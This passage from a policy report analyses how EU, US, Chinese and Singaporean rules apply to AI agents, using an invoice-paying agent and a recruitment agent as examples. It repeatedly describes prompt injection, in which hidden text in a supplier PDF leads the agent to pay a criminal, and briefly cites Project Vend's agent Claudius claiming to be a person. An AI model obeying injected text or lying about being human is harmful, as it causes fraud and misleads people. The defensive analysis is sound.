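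The choice of model also affects who supervises the agent. When one corporate group makes both the model and the agent, the Commission's AI Office generally has exclusive authority over the agent. The furniture maker's agent runs on another company's model, so a national authority would supervise it.

### The timetable after the Omnibus

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before the duties for most high-risk systems were due to start. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

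The Act's logging (Article 12) and human-oversight (Article 14) duties for high-risk systems therefore do not yet apply. If the furniture maker deployed its recruitment agent now with no log and no way for anyone to intervene, it would not breach either article, though it might well breach data-protection law.

Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others, according to the Parliament's timeline. National authorities were also behind schedule. Providers had a fair complaint, since they would have had to interpret broad requirements without the standards meant to explain them. The burden of the delay falls on job applicants, who will wait sixteen months longer for the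 Act's protection.

Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. A provider that keeps adding tools to an agent may find it hard to argue that the design has not changed significantly.

A change to an agent after its conformity assessment is a "substantial modification" if the assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the agent's intended purpose. Such a change can require a new assessment. Bristows describes three ways an agent may change after release: it may choose differently among documented tools, which the provider can anticipate and test; it may continue to learn from use; or its behaviour may drift as it accumulates memories or finds new uses for its tools. These changes can look the same from outside, so a provider needs dated records of the agent's tools, memory and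 permissions to show that it is still running the system it assessed.

### Large developers in three American states

California, New York and Illinois regulate companies that develop the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The training compute of the 200-billion-parameter model in the calculation above is less than an eighth of California's threshold. California's heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars.

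New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has adopted a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and it is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

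These laws bind the developer of the underlying AI model, whether or not anyone builds an agent on it. They would not bind the furniture maker, and probably not the accounting-software company. The thresholds are fairly easy to apply, because a company knows its own revenue and can estimate its training compute, but they are a poor guide to how dangerous a particular agent is. For example, a small firm could give an agent control of a hospital's records and fall outside all three laws.

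### Personal data

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, has a much lower threshold. It covers any automated processing of information about an identifiable living person, so it applies to the invoice agent and nearly every other agent that reads a mailbox. Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The controller is normally the furniture maker, while the software company acts as its processor and has fewer duties.

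Article 22 of the GDPR, which is particularly relevant to agents, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's recitals, which explain its purpose, give recruitment without human intervention as an example. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

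Human involvement doesn't affect the recruitment agent's class under the AI Act, but it is decisive under Article 22. The owner of the furniture company reads ten applications and chooses among them, so a person takes part in those decisions. Nobody reads the other fifty, so the agent's score is in practice the whole decision for those applicants, and Article 22 probably applies. The Court of Justice supported this kind of reasoning in a 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, when it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. Having the owner click "approve" on the fifty rejections would not solve the problem, because European data-protection authorities expect a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

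The invoice agent is a less obvious case, and a court might reasonably decide either way. A delayed payment of 3,200 euros could seriously affect a sole trader, but the merchant still has the same legal claim to the money, and a clerk can release it the next day.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Britain's version of Article 22. Companies may now make significant automated decisions more freely if they provide safeguards, including human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. In October 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, made enquiries and issued a call for evidence about agents. The French regulator, the CNIL, has published a note on agents. None of this creates new duties, but both regulators can enforce existing law against a company that uses an agent.

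Making legal duties depend on personal data works well for protecting the applicant but poorly for controlling the agent, because an agent can do damage that involves little or no personal data. An agent that wrongly paid 5,000 euros to a limited company might raise hardly any data-protection issue, and one that deleted a stock list would raise none.

### China and Singapore

China's main binding rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that use the technology without offering it to the public. The measures would cover an agent that books trips for consumers, but not one that a factory uses internally to handle invoices. China's binding rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025.

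Chinese technical standards marked "GB" are mandatory. Those marked "GB/T" are recommendations, though a regulator or a large customer may still expect a supplier to follow them. The labelling rules rely on a GB standard.

IMDA's voluntary framework is the only instrument here written specifically for agents. It also has the broadest scope, since it addresses any organisation that deploys an agent, whatever the purpose, model or data. IMDA would look closely at the invoice agent's irreversible payments, while the EU's binding law does not class the same agent as high-risk. Officials in Singapore, Britain and the EU have so far responded to agents mostly with guidance and consultations, and have left binding duties to broader laws.

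| Trigger | Instrument | Party bound | Legal force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI system that staff operate | AI Act, Article 4 | Provider and deployer | Binding | February 2025; softened July 2026 |
| Direct interaction with people | AI Act, Article 50 | Mainly the system provider | Binding | 2 August 2026 |
| A use listed in Annex III | AI Act, Article 6(2) | Provider and deployer | Adopted, not yet applicable | 2 December 2027 |
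| A regulated product or its safety component | AI Act, Article 6(1) | Provider and deployer | Adopted, not yet applicable | 2 August 2028 |
| A general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Act, Chapter V | Model provider | Binding | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| A frontier model; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | California SB 53 | Model developer | Binding | January 2026 |
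| A large frontier developer | New York RAISE Act | Model developer | Adopted, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027 |
| A large frontier developer | Illinois SB 315 | Model developer | Adopted, not yet in effect | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Personal data | GDPR | Controller and processor | Binding | May 2018 |
| Generative AI offered to the public in mainland China | Interim Measures | Service provider | Binding | August 2023 |
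| Deployment of an agent | Singapore's framework | Nobody; it addresses deployers | Voluntary | 2026 |

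## Documentation before deployment

From 2 December 2027, a company that wants to sell a recruitment agent in the EU will first have to write technical documentation, which gives regulators evidence that the agent meets the AI Act's requirements, and instructions for use, which explain to the deployer how to run it. The invoice agent needs neither because it is not high-risk, so the companies behind it can largely decide what to document.

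### The provider's two documents

Under the rule reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*, the provider must draw up the technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on the market and keep it up to date afterwards. Annex IV sets the minimum contents. For a recruitment agent, these include its purpose and version, the outside models and tools it relies on, the origin of its training data, its test results, its foreseeable harms and a plan for monitoring it after sale. According to the European Commission's copy of the annex, the provider must also assess what human oversight the agent needs and describe any changes already planned for it. Under the European Union's *Annex IV* (2024), the people responsible must sign and date all test reports, including those on the planned changes. Hogan Lovells notes that the provider then keeps the file for ten years.

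The dates and signatures matter because the agent may go on sale before anyone outside the company reads the file. A recital in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that, among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may currently need an outside assessor, so the provider of a recruitment agent does its own assessment. An authority might not open the file until a rejected applicant complains, and by then an undated test report would be little use as evidence. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes for outside assessors, which adds no paperwork for agents.

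Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may use a simplified form, which the Commission must design. The Commission must also publish a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before providers of recruitment agents will need one.

The European Commission's *Article 13* page explains that instructions for use should help deployers understand a system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions cover the system's accuracy, when it becomes risky, what oversight it needs and how to collect its logs. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow them. If the provider writes "do not reject an applicant on the score alone", a furniture maker using the system to screen applicants must comply.

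Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's performance measures (accuracy, consistency and robustness) fit agents badly, although robustness comes closest. A recruitment agent might extract qualifications from CVs with 98% accuracy and still send a rejection to the person its owner wanted to hire. A provider would serve its customers better by reporting how often the agent completes the whole task and what it does when it fails.

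### What model developers pass on

The accounting-software company can document its agent only as well as it understands the language model inside it. Article 53, which has applied since August 2025, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep one set of documents for the authorities and give another to companies that build on their models. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

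Annex XII requires the second set to include the tasks the model suits, the developer's acceptable-use policy, the model's size and architecture, the longest input it accepts, its licence, and the type and origin of its training data. It does not require test results or known failures. Article 53 requires the documents to give builders a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, but it leaves the amount of detail to the developer. A developer could complete every item in Annex XII without telling the software company what it most needs to know, which is how often the model follows instructions hidden in a PDF.

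The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models helps a little. Developers that sign it agree to answer requests for further information from these companies within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. For models with systemic risk, signatories also write two longer documents:

- The safety and security framework is the company's standing policy. It sets out how the company looks for severe risks, which test results would call for stronger precautions, and who is responsible.
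- The model report applies that policy to one model. It describes the model and its behaviour, gives the results of evaluations, lists the safeguards and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable.

Both go to the Commission's AI Office. The public gets summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The software company that connects the model to a bank has no right to the full versions, although they contain the most detailed account of how the model misbehaves. Secrecy is reasonable for the parts that would help an attacker, but harder to justify for a failure rate that a customer needs in order to set a payment limit. Even the full versions would leave some of the company's questions unanswered, because they focus on dangers such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model, and are unlikely to cover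 duplicate payments.

### When a customer changes the purpose

The amended Article 25(2) covers customers who use an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, gives an example involving Microsoft's products. If a recruiter uses Copilot to summarise CVs but judges the candidates personally, the employer remains a deployer. If the recruiting team builds an agent in Copilot Studio that scores and shortlists candidates, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system.

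The furniture maker would be in the same position if it bought an agent only for invoices and connected a screening tool itself. The accounting-software company would stop being the provider of that system, but it would still owe documentation, warnings about known failures and access for testing. For example, it might hand over its test reports, warn that the agent often misreads two-column CVs, and open a test account where the furniture maker could run 300 old applications.

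Before the Omnibus, Article 25(2) required cooperation and technical access. The European Union has now named the three items and made breaches of the article punishable by fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duty takes effect with the rest of the high-risk rules.

There is a fair argument for exempting providers that have clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A company that has tested its agent only on invoices knows nothing useful about how it treats job applicants, and it should not have to support every use a customer invents. The exclusion works if it persuades the furniture maker to buy a proper recruitment system instead. But a provider can write an exclusion in one sentence, and the exemption would remove the provider's help in exactly the cases where a customer has ignored the warning.

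Courts will have to decide what "clearly" means. They could sensibly borrow the test for disclaimers in the Commission's draft guidelines on classification. A software company would then still owe the help if its own advertising contradicted its terms.

Article 25(4) may give the furniture maker another way to get the information it needs. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier of an AI system, model or tool used in it to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, though not of general-purpose models, and has no exception for suppliers that ruled out high-risk uses. The furniture maker could argue that the software company is now such a supplier. The company could answer that this reading would make the exception in Article 25(2) pointless, which is the stronger argument.

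### An inventory for the invoice agent

None of these rules requires anyone to describe the invoice agent as a whole. The GDPR's record of processing would normally cover the sole traders' personal data, but it has no field for a payment limit. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a provider's first task is an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A deployer can write a useful version of this inventory on one page.

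| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices to orders, record them and pay them |
| Named owner | Ines Moreau, head of accounts, who can switch the agent off |
| Model | Name, version and date; the software company controls updates |
| Tools and permissions | Mailbox: read and reply. Web search: read. Ledger: read and add entries, no deletions. Bank: pay approved suppliers, no changes to account details |
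| Data sources | Supplier emails and attachments, web pages, orders, the ledger, the agent's own memory |
| People affected | Suppliers, including sole traders |
| Spending limit | 5,000 euros per invoice without approval, enforced in the payment tool; no daily total |
| Checkpoint | A clerk approves each payment above 5,000 euros |
| Known failures | May pay twice if the bank connection drops; may follow hidden text in a PDF; sometimes rejects the second half of a split timber bill as a duplicate |
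| Last review | 1 December 2026 |

The entry on spending lists a limit per invoice but none per day. If the agent handles 200 invoices a day, it could pay out a million euros daily without approval. A fraudster who knew the limit would send several invoices below it. The furniture maker could add a daily limit to the payment tool, set a little above its total for the busiest day last year.

Listing a failure is only useful if someone acts on it. For the first failure here, the owner could ask the software company to attach the invoice number to every payment, so that the bank recognises a repeat. The third may need only a note to the clerk. The owner must be a particular person with the authority to make such decisions, because a fault assigned to "the finance team" can go unfixed for a long time.

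### What developers publish about their agents

To fill in the rows on the model and its known failures, a buyer will usually start with what the developer has published. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined that material for 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, then applied three sets of criteria. An agent had to act with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls, change things in its surroundings and adapt to new tasks. It had to be a public, general-purpose product that people could use without programming. The product or its developer also had to be prominent, for instance by having 10,000 web searches or being a company worth at least a billion dollars.

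The selection contains 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business workflows. Seven of the researchers used only public information to fill in 45 fields for each product, or 1,350 in all. Each handled a category of questions for all the products, which should have kept the judgements consistent across products. At least one other researcher checked every entry. The team then gave the companies four weeks to correct the results. Only 23% replied, and four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

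| Published information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Bug bounty or other channel for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
| Reference to an AI safety framework | 15 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Internal safety results | 5 at most |
| System card (a safety report) for the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

The paper counts only two system cards in one passage but lists four in its main findings: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Claude, ChatGPT and Codex were the three products with documented outside tests.

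Most of the missing information concerns safety. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact (56%), but only 92 of the other 1,110 fields were empty (about 8%), so the companies are evidently able to describe their products. Among business platforms, the products most similar to the invoice agent, 66% of the safety fields were empty, compared with 44% for chat products.

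A company with an empty field may have run thorough tests and kept them private, or shown them only to customers who signed a confidentiality agreement. HubSpot, for example, reported that an outside firm had tried to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results. The researchers wrote "None found" when they could find nothing public and "None" only when they had confirmed that nothing existed. They did not test the agents themselves, and they searched documents mainly in English and Mandarin. The companies' silence after a chance to correct the entries is slightly stronger evidence that they did no testing, though many firms ignore emails from academics. A published safety framework is weak evidence that a company tested a particular agent, because it describes what the company intends to do for its products in general.

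The Index supports the narrower conclusion that, at the end of 2025, nobody could check the safety of most leading agents from public documents. A furniture maker that cannot demand private documents is in much the same position as if the tests did not exist. The Index also left out agents built for a single field, such as bookkeeping. Its website still showed the 2025 edition in June 2026, and no newer one seems to have appeared, though some of the 30 companies have probably published more since.

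### When the agent changes

Even complete documentation describes an agent only as it was when the documentation was written. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the AI Act for regulating AI as a series of separate artefacts, when much of an agent's risk comes from the setting in which it works. Staufer and colleagues add that dangerous behaviour can come from an agent's planning, tools and memory as well as its model, so documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers.

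A small change can have a large effect because tools are risky in combination. The invoice agent's four tools form six pairs:

4 × 3 / 2 = 6

A fifth tool adds four more pairs, and ten tools would make 45. Suppose the software company adds a tool for editing supplier records. Anyone who reviewed it alone would probably approve it, because it only corrects addresses and account numbers. But combined with the mailbox and the bank connection, it again allows the fraud in which hidden text in a PDF causes the agent to send a payment to a criminal's account.

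The criticism of the Act is partly unfair. Providers have to keep the technical documentation up to date, and Annex IV lets them describe future changes in advance, which generally spares them a new assessment later. The provider of a recruitment agent could state that it will switch to a newer model only if the agent passes the same tests again. Nobody has yet tested how broad such a plan may be, but "we may add further tools" would surely be too vague. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes, however, that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

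The criticism is stronger for changes that deployers make. If the furniture maker connects its invoice agent to a new tool and the purpose stays the same, no provider has to update a document, and the furniture maker has no technical documentation of its own. The exemption for high-risk systems already on the market also rewards providers for leaving a design unchanged, because one unit lawfully sold before the deadline exempts later sales of the same design. CMS calls this a "strategically valuable opportunity". The exemption also gives providers a reason to delay a safety improvement or to describe a large change as a small one.

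A better approach is to decide beforehand which changes require a fresh review. IMDA added advice on change management to its framework in 2026, because small changes can have large effects as systems become more complex. The Code of Practice similarly requires signatories to update their report on a model with systemic risk when they have reason to think that the safety argument no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools or people have begun to use it differently. They generally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

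The furniture maker could attach a short list to its inventory:

| Change | What happens before the agent uses it |
|---|---|
| New tool or wider permission | The owner reviews it with all the existing tools and repeats the tests with hostile PDFs |
| New model version | The agent processes a fixed set of old invoices again, including every known failure |
| Higher spending limit | The owner and a director approve it |
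| New instructions | The agent repeats a smaller set of tests |
| New supplier on the approved list | The clerk confirms the bank details by telephone; no review of the agent |

The last row matters because a company that reviews everything will soon stop reviewing properly. A list that is too strict could also delay security fixes, so the owner needs the power to install an urgent fix before testing it, then test it the same day.

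Repeating old tests gives limited assurance. Suppose a new model version would get 1.5% of invoices wrong, and the furniture maker tries it on 200 old ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that it makes no mistake at all is:

0.985^200 ≈ 0.05

A model that bad would pass about one test in twenty. To be equally sure of catching an error rate of 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 invoices, or fifteen days' work at 200 a day. The agent can process them quickly in a test account, but someone has to know the right answer for each. The company should choose invoices that have caused trouble before, since a random sample would contain few of them.

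Some changes would never trigger a review under such a list. The agent's memory can fill up with misleading notes even if nobody changes a setting, and reviews at fixed intervals would at least limit how long those notes last. A supplier may also replace the model without notice. HubSpot's platform, for example, selects the model automatically, so its customers cannot simply keep the version they tested. The furniture maker should ask for a contract that guarantees advance notice of model changes and a period in which it can still use the old version. If the software company refuses, the furniture maker can run its fixed set of invoices every week and treat any unexplained change in the results as a new version.

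## Telling people that an agent is acting, and for whom

The timber merchant, who will never see the invoice agent's inventory or test results, receives an email asking why invoice 1187 has no order number and may well assume that a clerk wrote it. Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires the provider of an AI system intended to interact directly with people to design it so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. In this example, the duty falls on the accounting-software company.

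The article does not mention agents. The detail on agents comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, which are non-binding (paragraph 5). They have probably been formally adopted, but this is not certain. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the July decision approved only the content, and the guidelines would apply only once they were formally adopted, after all language versions were ready. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted but gives no adoption date, and it offers versions in only 23 of the EU's 24 official languages (Romanian is missing). This uncertainty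 matters little in practice, because Article 50(1) binds providers either way.

### Which contacts count

Paragraph 30 sets four conditions: the system must be an AI system, it must be intended to interact, the interaction must be direct, and it must be with natural persons. One message and one reply are enough for an interaction, even if the agent writes first. Natural persons include people acting in a professional capacity, so being in business does not exclude the merchant from the protection.

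The contact is not direct if a clerk properly reviews the agent's draft and sends it as the merchant's main correspondent. But the duty still applies if the clerk could review the draft and doesn't. For example, if a clerk releases forty unread drafts with one click, those emails would still need a label.

Paragraph 31 applies these conditions to an agent's contact with the person instructing it and with anyone else it meets during the task, for instance while handling correspondence or negotiating a contract. The user should be reminded at key steps, such as authorisation, and when the agent relies on another AI system's output. For example, the clerk might see in an approval request that the delivery date came from the merchant's own agent. Third parties should learn that the agent is artificial and whom it acts for.

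Providers often cannot predict whether an agent will interact with people, or with whom. An all-purpose office agent might spend a year updating spreadsheets and then start writing to suppliers because a customer connected it to a mailbox. Under paragraph 31, a provider that cannot reliably rule out such contact before sale should build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instructions. The agent should then disclose that it is an AI wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely, including a person who represents a company. As with the payment limit, using a tool for this is more reliable than using the prompt, and the mail tool can add the disclosure to every message.

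The requirement to name whom the agent acts for has a weaker legal basis. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, and paragraph 35, on the content of the notice, adds nothing to this. The European Commission says the addition is needed for transparency about delegated authority and accountability. That is sensible, because a merchant who learns only that "an AI" has queried a bill still doesn't know whom to contact. But a provider could plausibly argue in court that the Commission has added a duty that lawmakers did not enact.

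### When it is obvious

The exception applies if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would recognise the AI. Paragraph 45 limits it to cases that leave "almost no doubt", and paragraph 42 puts the burden on the provider to show this.

The clerk probably falls within it, since one of the Commission's examples is an internal procurement assistant for properly trained staff who know that they are using AI. The merchant falls outside it, because people who know that agents exist may still not recognise one in their inbox. A professional audience may count as better informed (paragraph 44), so a provider might have a stronger argument in a trade where agents already sent nearly all the invoices and reminders.

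### The invoice agent's emails

Paragraph 36 gives an almost identical example, an email from an agent with an AI label at the top. The invoice agent's emails could open with "An AI agent sent this message on behalf of", followed by the furniture maker's name and a phone number for Ines Moreau, the head of accounts. Article 50(1) does not require the phone number, but the merchant may need it more than the label.

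A clause in the terms and conditions, a signature such as "your accounts assistant", a statement that "this system uses LLMs", or an invisible watermark would not be enough on its own under paragraph 38. Article 50(2) separately requires providers to put machine-readable marks on generated text, so some emails will need both a mark and a notice. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes a narrow exemption from marking for some business-to-business uses. The EU's code of practice on AI-generated content covers the marks but not the notice under Article 50(1), which providers have to design themselves.

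One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough (paragraph 40), but riskier settings, such as complaints handling, also need reminders. For email, a label on every message is safer because a colleague may open the thread halfway through. The agent must also disclose what it is whenever somebody asks. Claudius, the shopkeeping agent in Project Vend, would have failed this requirement when it claimed to be a person.

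| Message | Label needed? | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails the timber merchant about a missing order number | Yes | 30, 31, 36 |
| The agent writes to the shared accounts mailbox of a large company | Yes, since a person may read it | 31 |
| A clerk reviews the agent's draft and sends it personally | No | 30(iii) |
| A clerk releases a batch of drafts without reading them | Yes | 30(iii) |
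| The agent asks a trained clerk to approve a payment | Probably not | 45 |
| The agent answers a request that only software will process | No | 30(iv) |

Article 50(1) does not require notice to job applicants whom the recruitment agent ranks but never contacts. From December 2027, Article 26(11) will partly fill that gap by requiring deployers of high-risk systems that make or assist decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system's use.

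### When only another agent reads the message

Suppose the merchant also uses an agent, which asks the invoice agent whether the furniture maker has paid invoice 1187. The invoice agent returns the invoice number, the word "paid" and a date. Paragraph 30(iv) excludes such exchanges between AI systems if nobody intends the output to reach a person, so the reply needs no label.

The exclusion depends on where the message ends up, which the sender may not control. If the two agents use a dedicated connection that accepts only structured data, the software company can be fairly confident that no person will read it. If they use ordinary email, the merchant might read the message. A label takes only one line, so the agent should add it to every email and leave it out only on the dedicated connection.

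Relayed messages are harder to classify. The merchant's agent might receive an offer of early payment at a 2% discount and summarise it for the merchant. The merchant would know that the summary came from a machine, but not that the offer did. Paragraph 31 also covers agents that work with other agents in contact with people, which suggests that the invoice agent should disclose itself here too. The merchant's agent could still leave that notice out of its summary, and no paragraph clearly requires it to pass the notice on.

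A more basic weakness of visible labels is that anyone can type one. The fraudster who hid instructions in a PDF could also put a correct AI label on the email, with the furniture maker's name in it. Article 50(1) makes honest senders disclose themselves but gives recipients no way to check the disclosure.

### Identifiers that software can check

Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed agent identifiers in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier would show whether an agent was involved in an interaction and which one, and could link to information about the system and the people behind it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan, Wei and colleagues, made identifiers part of a larger set of shared technical systems outside the agents, comparable to HTTPS, which secures websites. One of these systems, identity binding, ties an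 agent's actions to a legally responsible person or company.

The Commission has begun to borrow from this approach. Paragraph 36 lists identifiers and credentials among the ways an agent can disclose itself. A footnote suggests that the EU's Digital Identity Wallets, and the proposed European Business Wallets, could hold electronic statements confirming an agent's identity and authority.

Most designs rely on digital signatures. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may see. For a message *m*:

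signature = Sign(private key, *m*)

Verify(public key, *m*, signature) = true or false

Verification succeeds only if the signer held the matching private key and nobody has changed the message since. If someone alters 3,200 euros to 4,800 on the way, it fails. No single standard yet prescribes how agents should use such signatures, but a typical sequence for the invoice agent would be:

1. An issuer checks the furniture maker's entry in the commercial register and signs a statement that a certain public key belongs to that company.
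2. The company confirms that the approved version of the agent's software is running, and the software creates a pair of keys for the agent.
3. The company signs a credential for the agent. This contains the agent's identifier and public key, names the company as the responsible party, lists what the agent may do and expires that evening.
4. When the agent contacts the merchant's system, the software around the model adds the recipient, the time and a one-time number to the message, then signs everything with the agent's private key. The model never handles the key, so hidden text cannot trick it into revealing the key.
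5. The merchant's software checks the message against the agent's public key, the credential against the company's public key, and the statement about the company against an issuer it trusts.
6. It also checks that the credential is still valid, that the one-time number is new and that the agent has permission for what it is asking.

The last check is separate because knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that it may perform the action on somebody's behalf (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, 2026). The merchant's system may confirm that a request came from the furniture maker's agent and still refuse to let the agent change a delivery address.

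The American standards agency NIST recommends that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. A company could instead give its agent a clerk's login, but then the bank could not tell the agent's payments from the clerk's. Separate identifiers also make logs much more useful.

### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Suppose the invoice agent reads the bills and a second agent makes the payments. In the simplest arrangement, the invoice agent lends the payment agent its credential. The bank would then see only the invoice agent, and the payment agent would have all of the invoice agent's permissions, including access to the mailbox.

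A safer method is token exchange. The invoice agent presents its credential to the company's authorisation server, a program that issues digital passes, and requests a narrower pass in the payment agent's name. The server checks that the invoice agent holds every permission it is delegating. It then issues a pass that records the chain from the company through the invoice agent to the payment agent. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* includes this method, along with short-lived credentials, in its outline of a corporate system.

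| Holder | Permission | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Read the mailbox; update the ledger; pay approved suppliers up to 5,000 euros per invoice | That evening |
| Payment agent | Pay invoice 1187, up to 3,200 euros, to the merchant's existing account | After ten minutes |
| Payment tool | Make that one payment | After one use |

Each row of the table grants no more authority than the row above it. If an attacker persuades the payment agent to send 4,800 euros to a new account, the payment tool rejects the payment because the pass covers neither the sum nor the account. *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents*, the Foundation for American Innovation's response to NIST, combines this limit with requirements that each chain of delegation start with a human and that each pass be tied to what that human wanted done.

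Restricting each agent's permissions does not limit what the agents can do in total. Suppose a company allows its invoice agent to spend 50,000 euros a day, and that agent creates ten payment agents with the same daily limit. No payment agent has a higher limit than the invoice agent, but together they could pay out 500,000 euros a day. To prevent this, the payment tool would need to keep one running total for all of them. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified two main unresolved gaps: limits on what agents can do in combination, and enforcement at each tool call. They concluded that few documented deployments reliably make every consequential action traceable to a human, limited to what that human delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. A literature review can miss well-built private systems, so this is better evidence about published designs than about what banks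 run internally.

### Spoofing and theft

Signatures make it hard to invent an identity, so a fraudster would do better to steal one. Many access tokens work for whoever holds them. In September NIST (2026) published final guidelines on keeping such tokens away from attackers. Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen token, and tying a token to a private key means a thief needs both.

A fraudster may also register a real company with a name close to the timber merchant's and obtain a valid credential for its agent. The signatures would all be valid, so the furniture maker has to check that the identifier matches the one it recorded when it approved the supplier, rather than rely on the name.

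No identity system stops prompt injection. If hidden text in a PDF causes the invoice agent to pay a criminal, the request still carries the right identifier, a genuine signature and a valid credential. The identifier helps mainly afterwards, by showing which agent paid and for whom.

### Anonymity

A person using an agent may need anonymity far more than a company buying timber does. Someone might use an agent to compare clinic prices, contact a debt adviser and look for a new job. If the agent shows the same identifier each time, anyone who can combine the records learns about all three.

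Paragraph 31 creates a problem even without a technical identifier. Read literally, it requires the agent to give every receptionist it contacts the name of the person it acts for, though a human caller could ask about prices without giving a name. The AI Act's exemption for personal use relieves the user of duties but not the provider, so it does not solve the problem. The Commission could have limited the requirement to dealings with legal or financial consequences, such as placing an order. A court could reasonably narrow the paragraph in the same way.

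Technical designs offer some compromises. The agent could use a different identifier with each organisation, while a trusted issuer kept the link to the person it acts for and disclosed it only under a court order. Personhood credentials go further and let people prove that they are human without revealing who they are. But if agents could use a new identifier for every task, a dishonest one could return as soon as somebody blocked it. The right choice depends on what the agent is doing. A clinic can quote a price without knowing the person's name, but a merchant extending 60 days' credit needs to know who owes the money.

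### Who would run a registry

Somebody has to keep the registry that recipients check, and remove entries when a key leaks or a company closes. This is easy inside one company. Outside it, who keeps the registry depends on what the parties share, and Reid and colleagues distinguish two cases. Organisations that use a common platform under agreed rules can let the platform's operator keep the registry. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and the report for the Australian government lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure.

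Several groups want to supply systems for identifying agents. Technology vendors already build registries for corporate customers, according to NIST. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, and FIDO, an industry alliance for secure logins, among the organisations working on ways to verify agents. Governments are not clearly ahead. Doug Cossa, an American intelligence official, said in August that the US government lacked a unified system across its agencies for establishing agents' identities (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

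Each candidate for running a registry of agents has drawbacks. A large AI developer could see which agents its rivals' customers use, and could refuse to list some of those agents. A government registry might become a record of what citizens do online. Any single registry would also attract attackers. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified websites' identities, issued themselves false certificates for Google and many other sites.

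A registry of companies would probably work better for the invoice agent than a registry of agents. Commercial registers already exist, and each company could vouch for its own agents with the signatures described above. Sub-agents that exist for ten minutes would not need a public entry, and the company's entry would identify the party responsible for the payment. This works less well for private individuals, who are not in commercial registers, though the EU's wallets might help there. It would also do little about a company that vouches for its agents carelessly, unless recipients started to refuse its agents.

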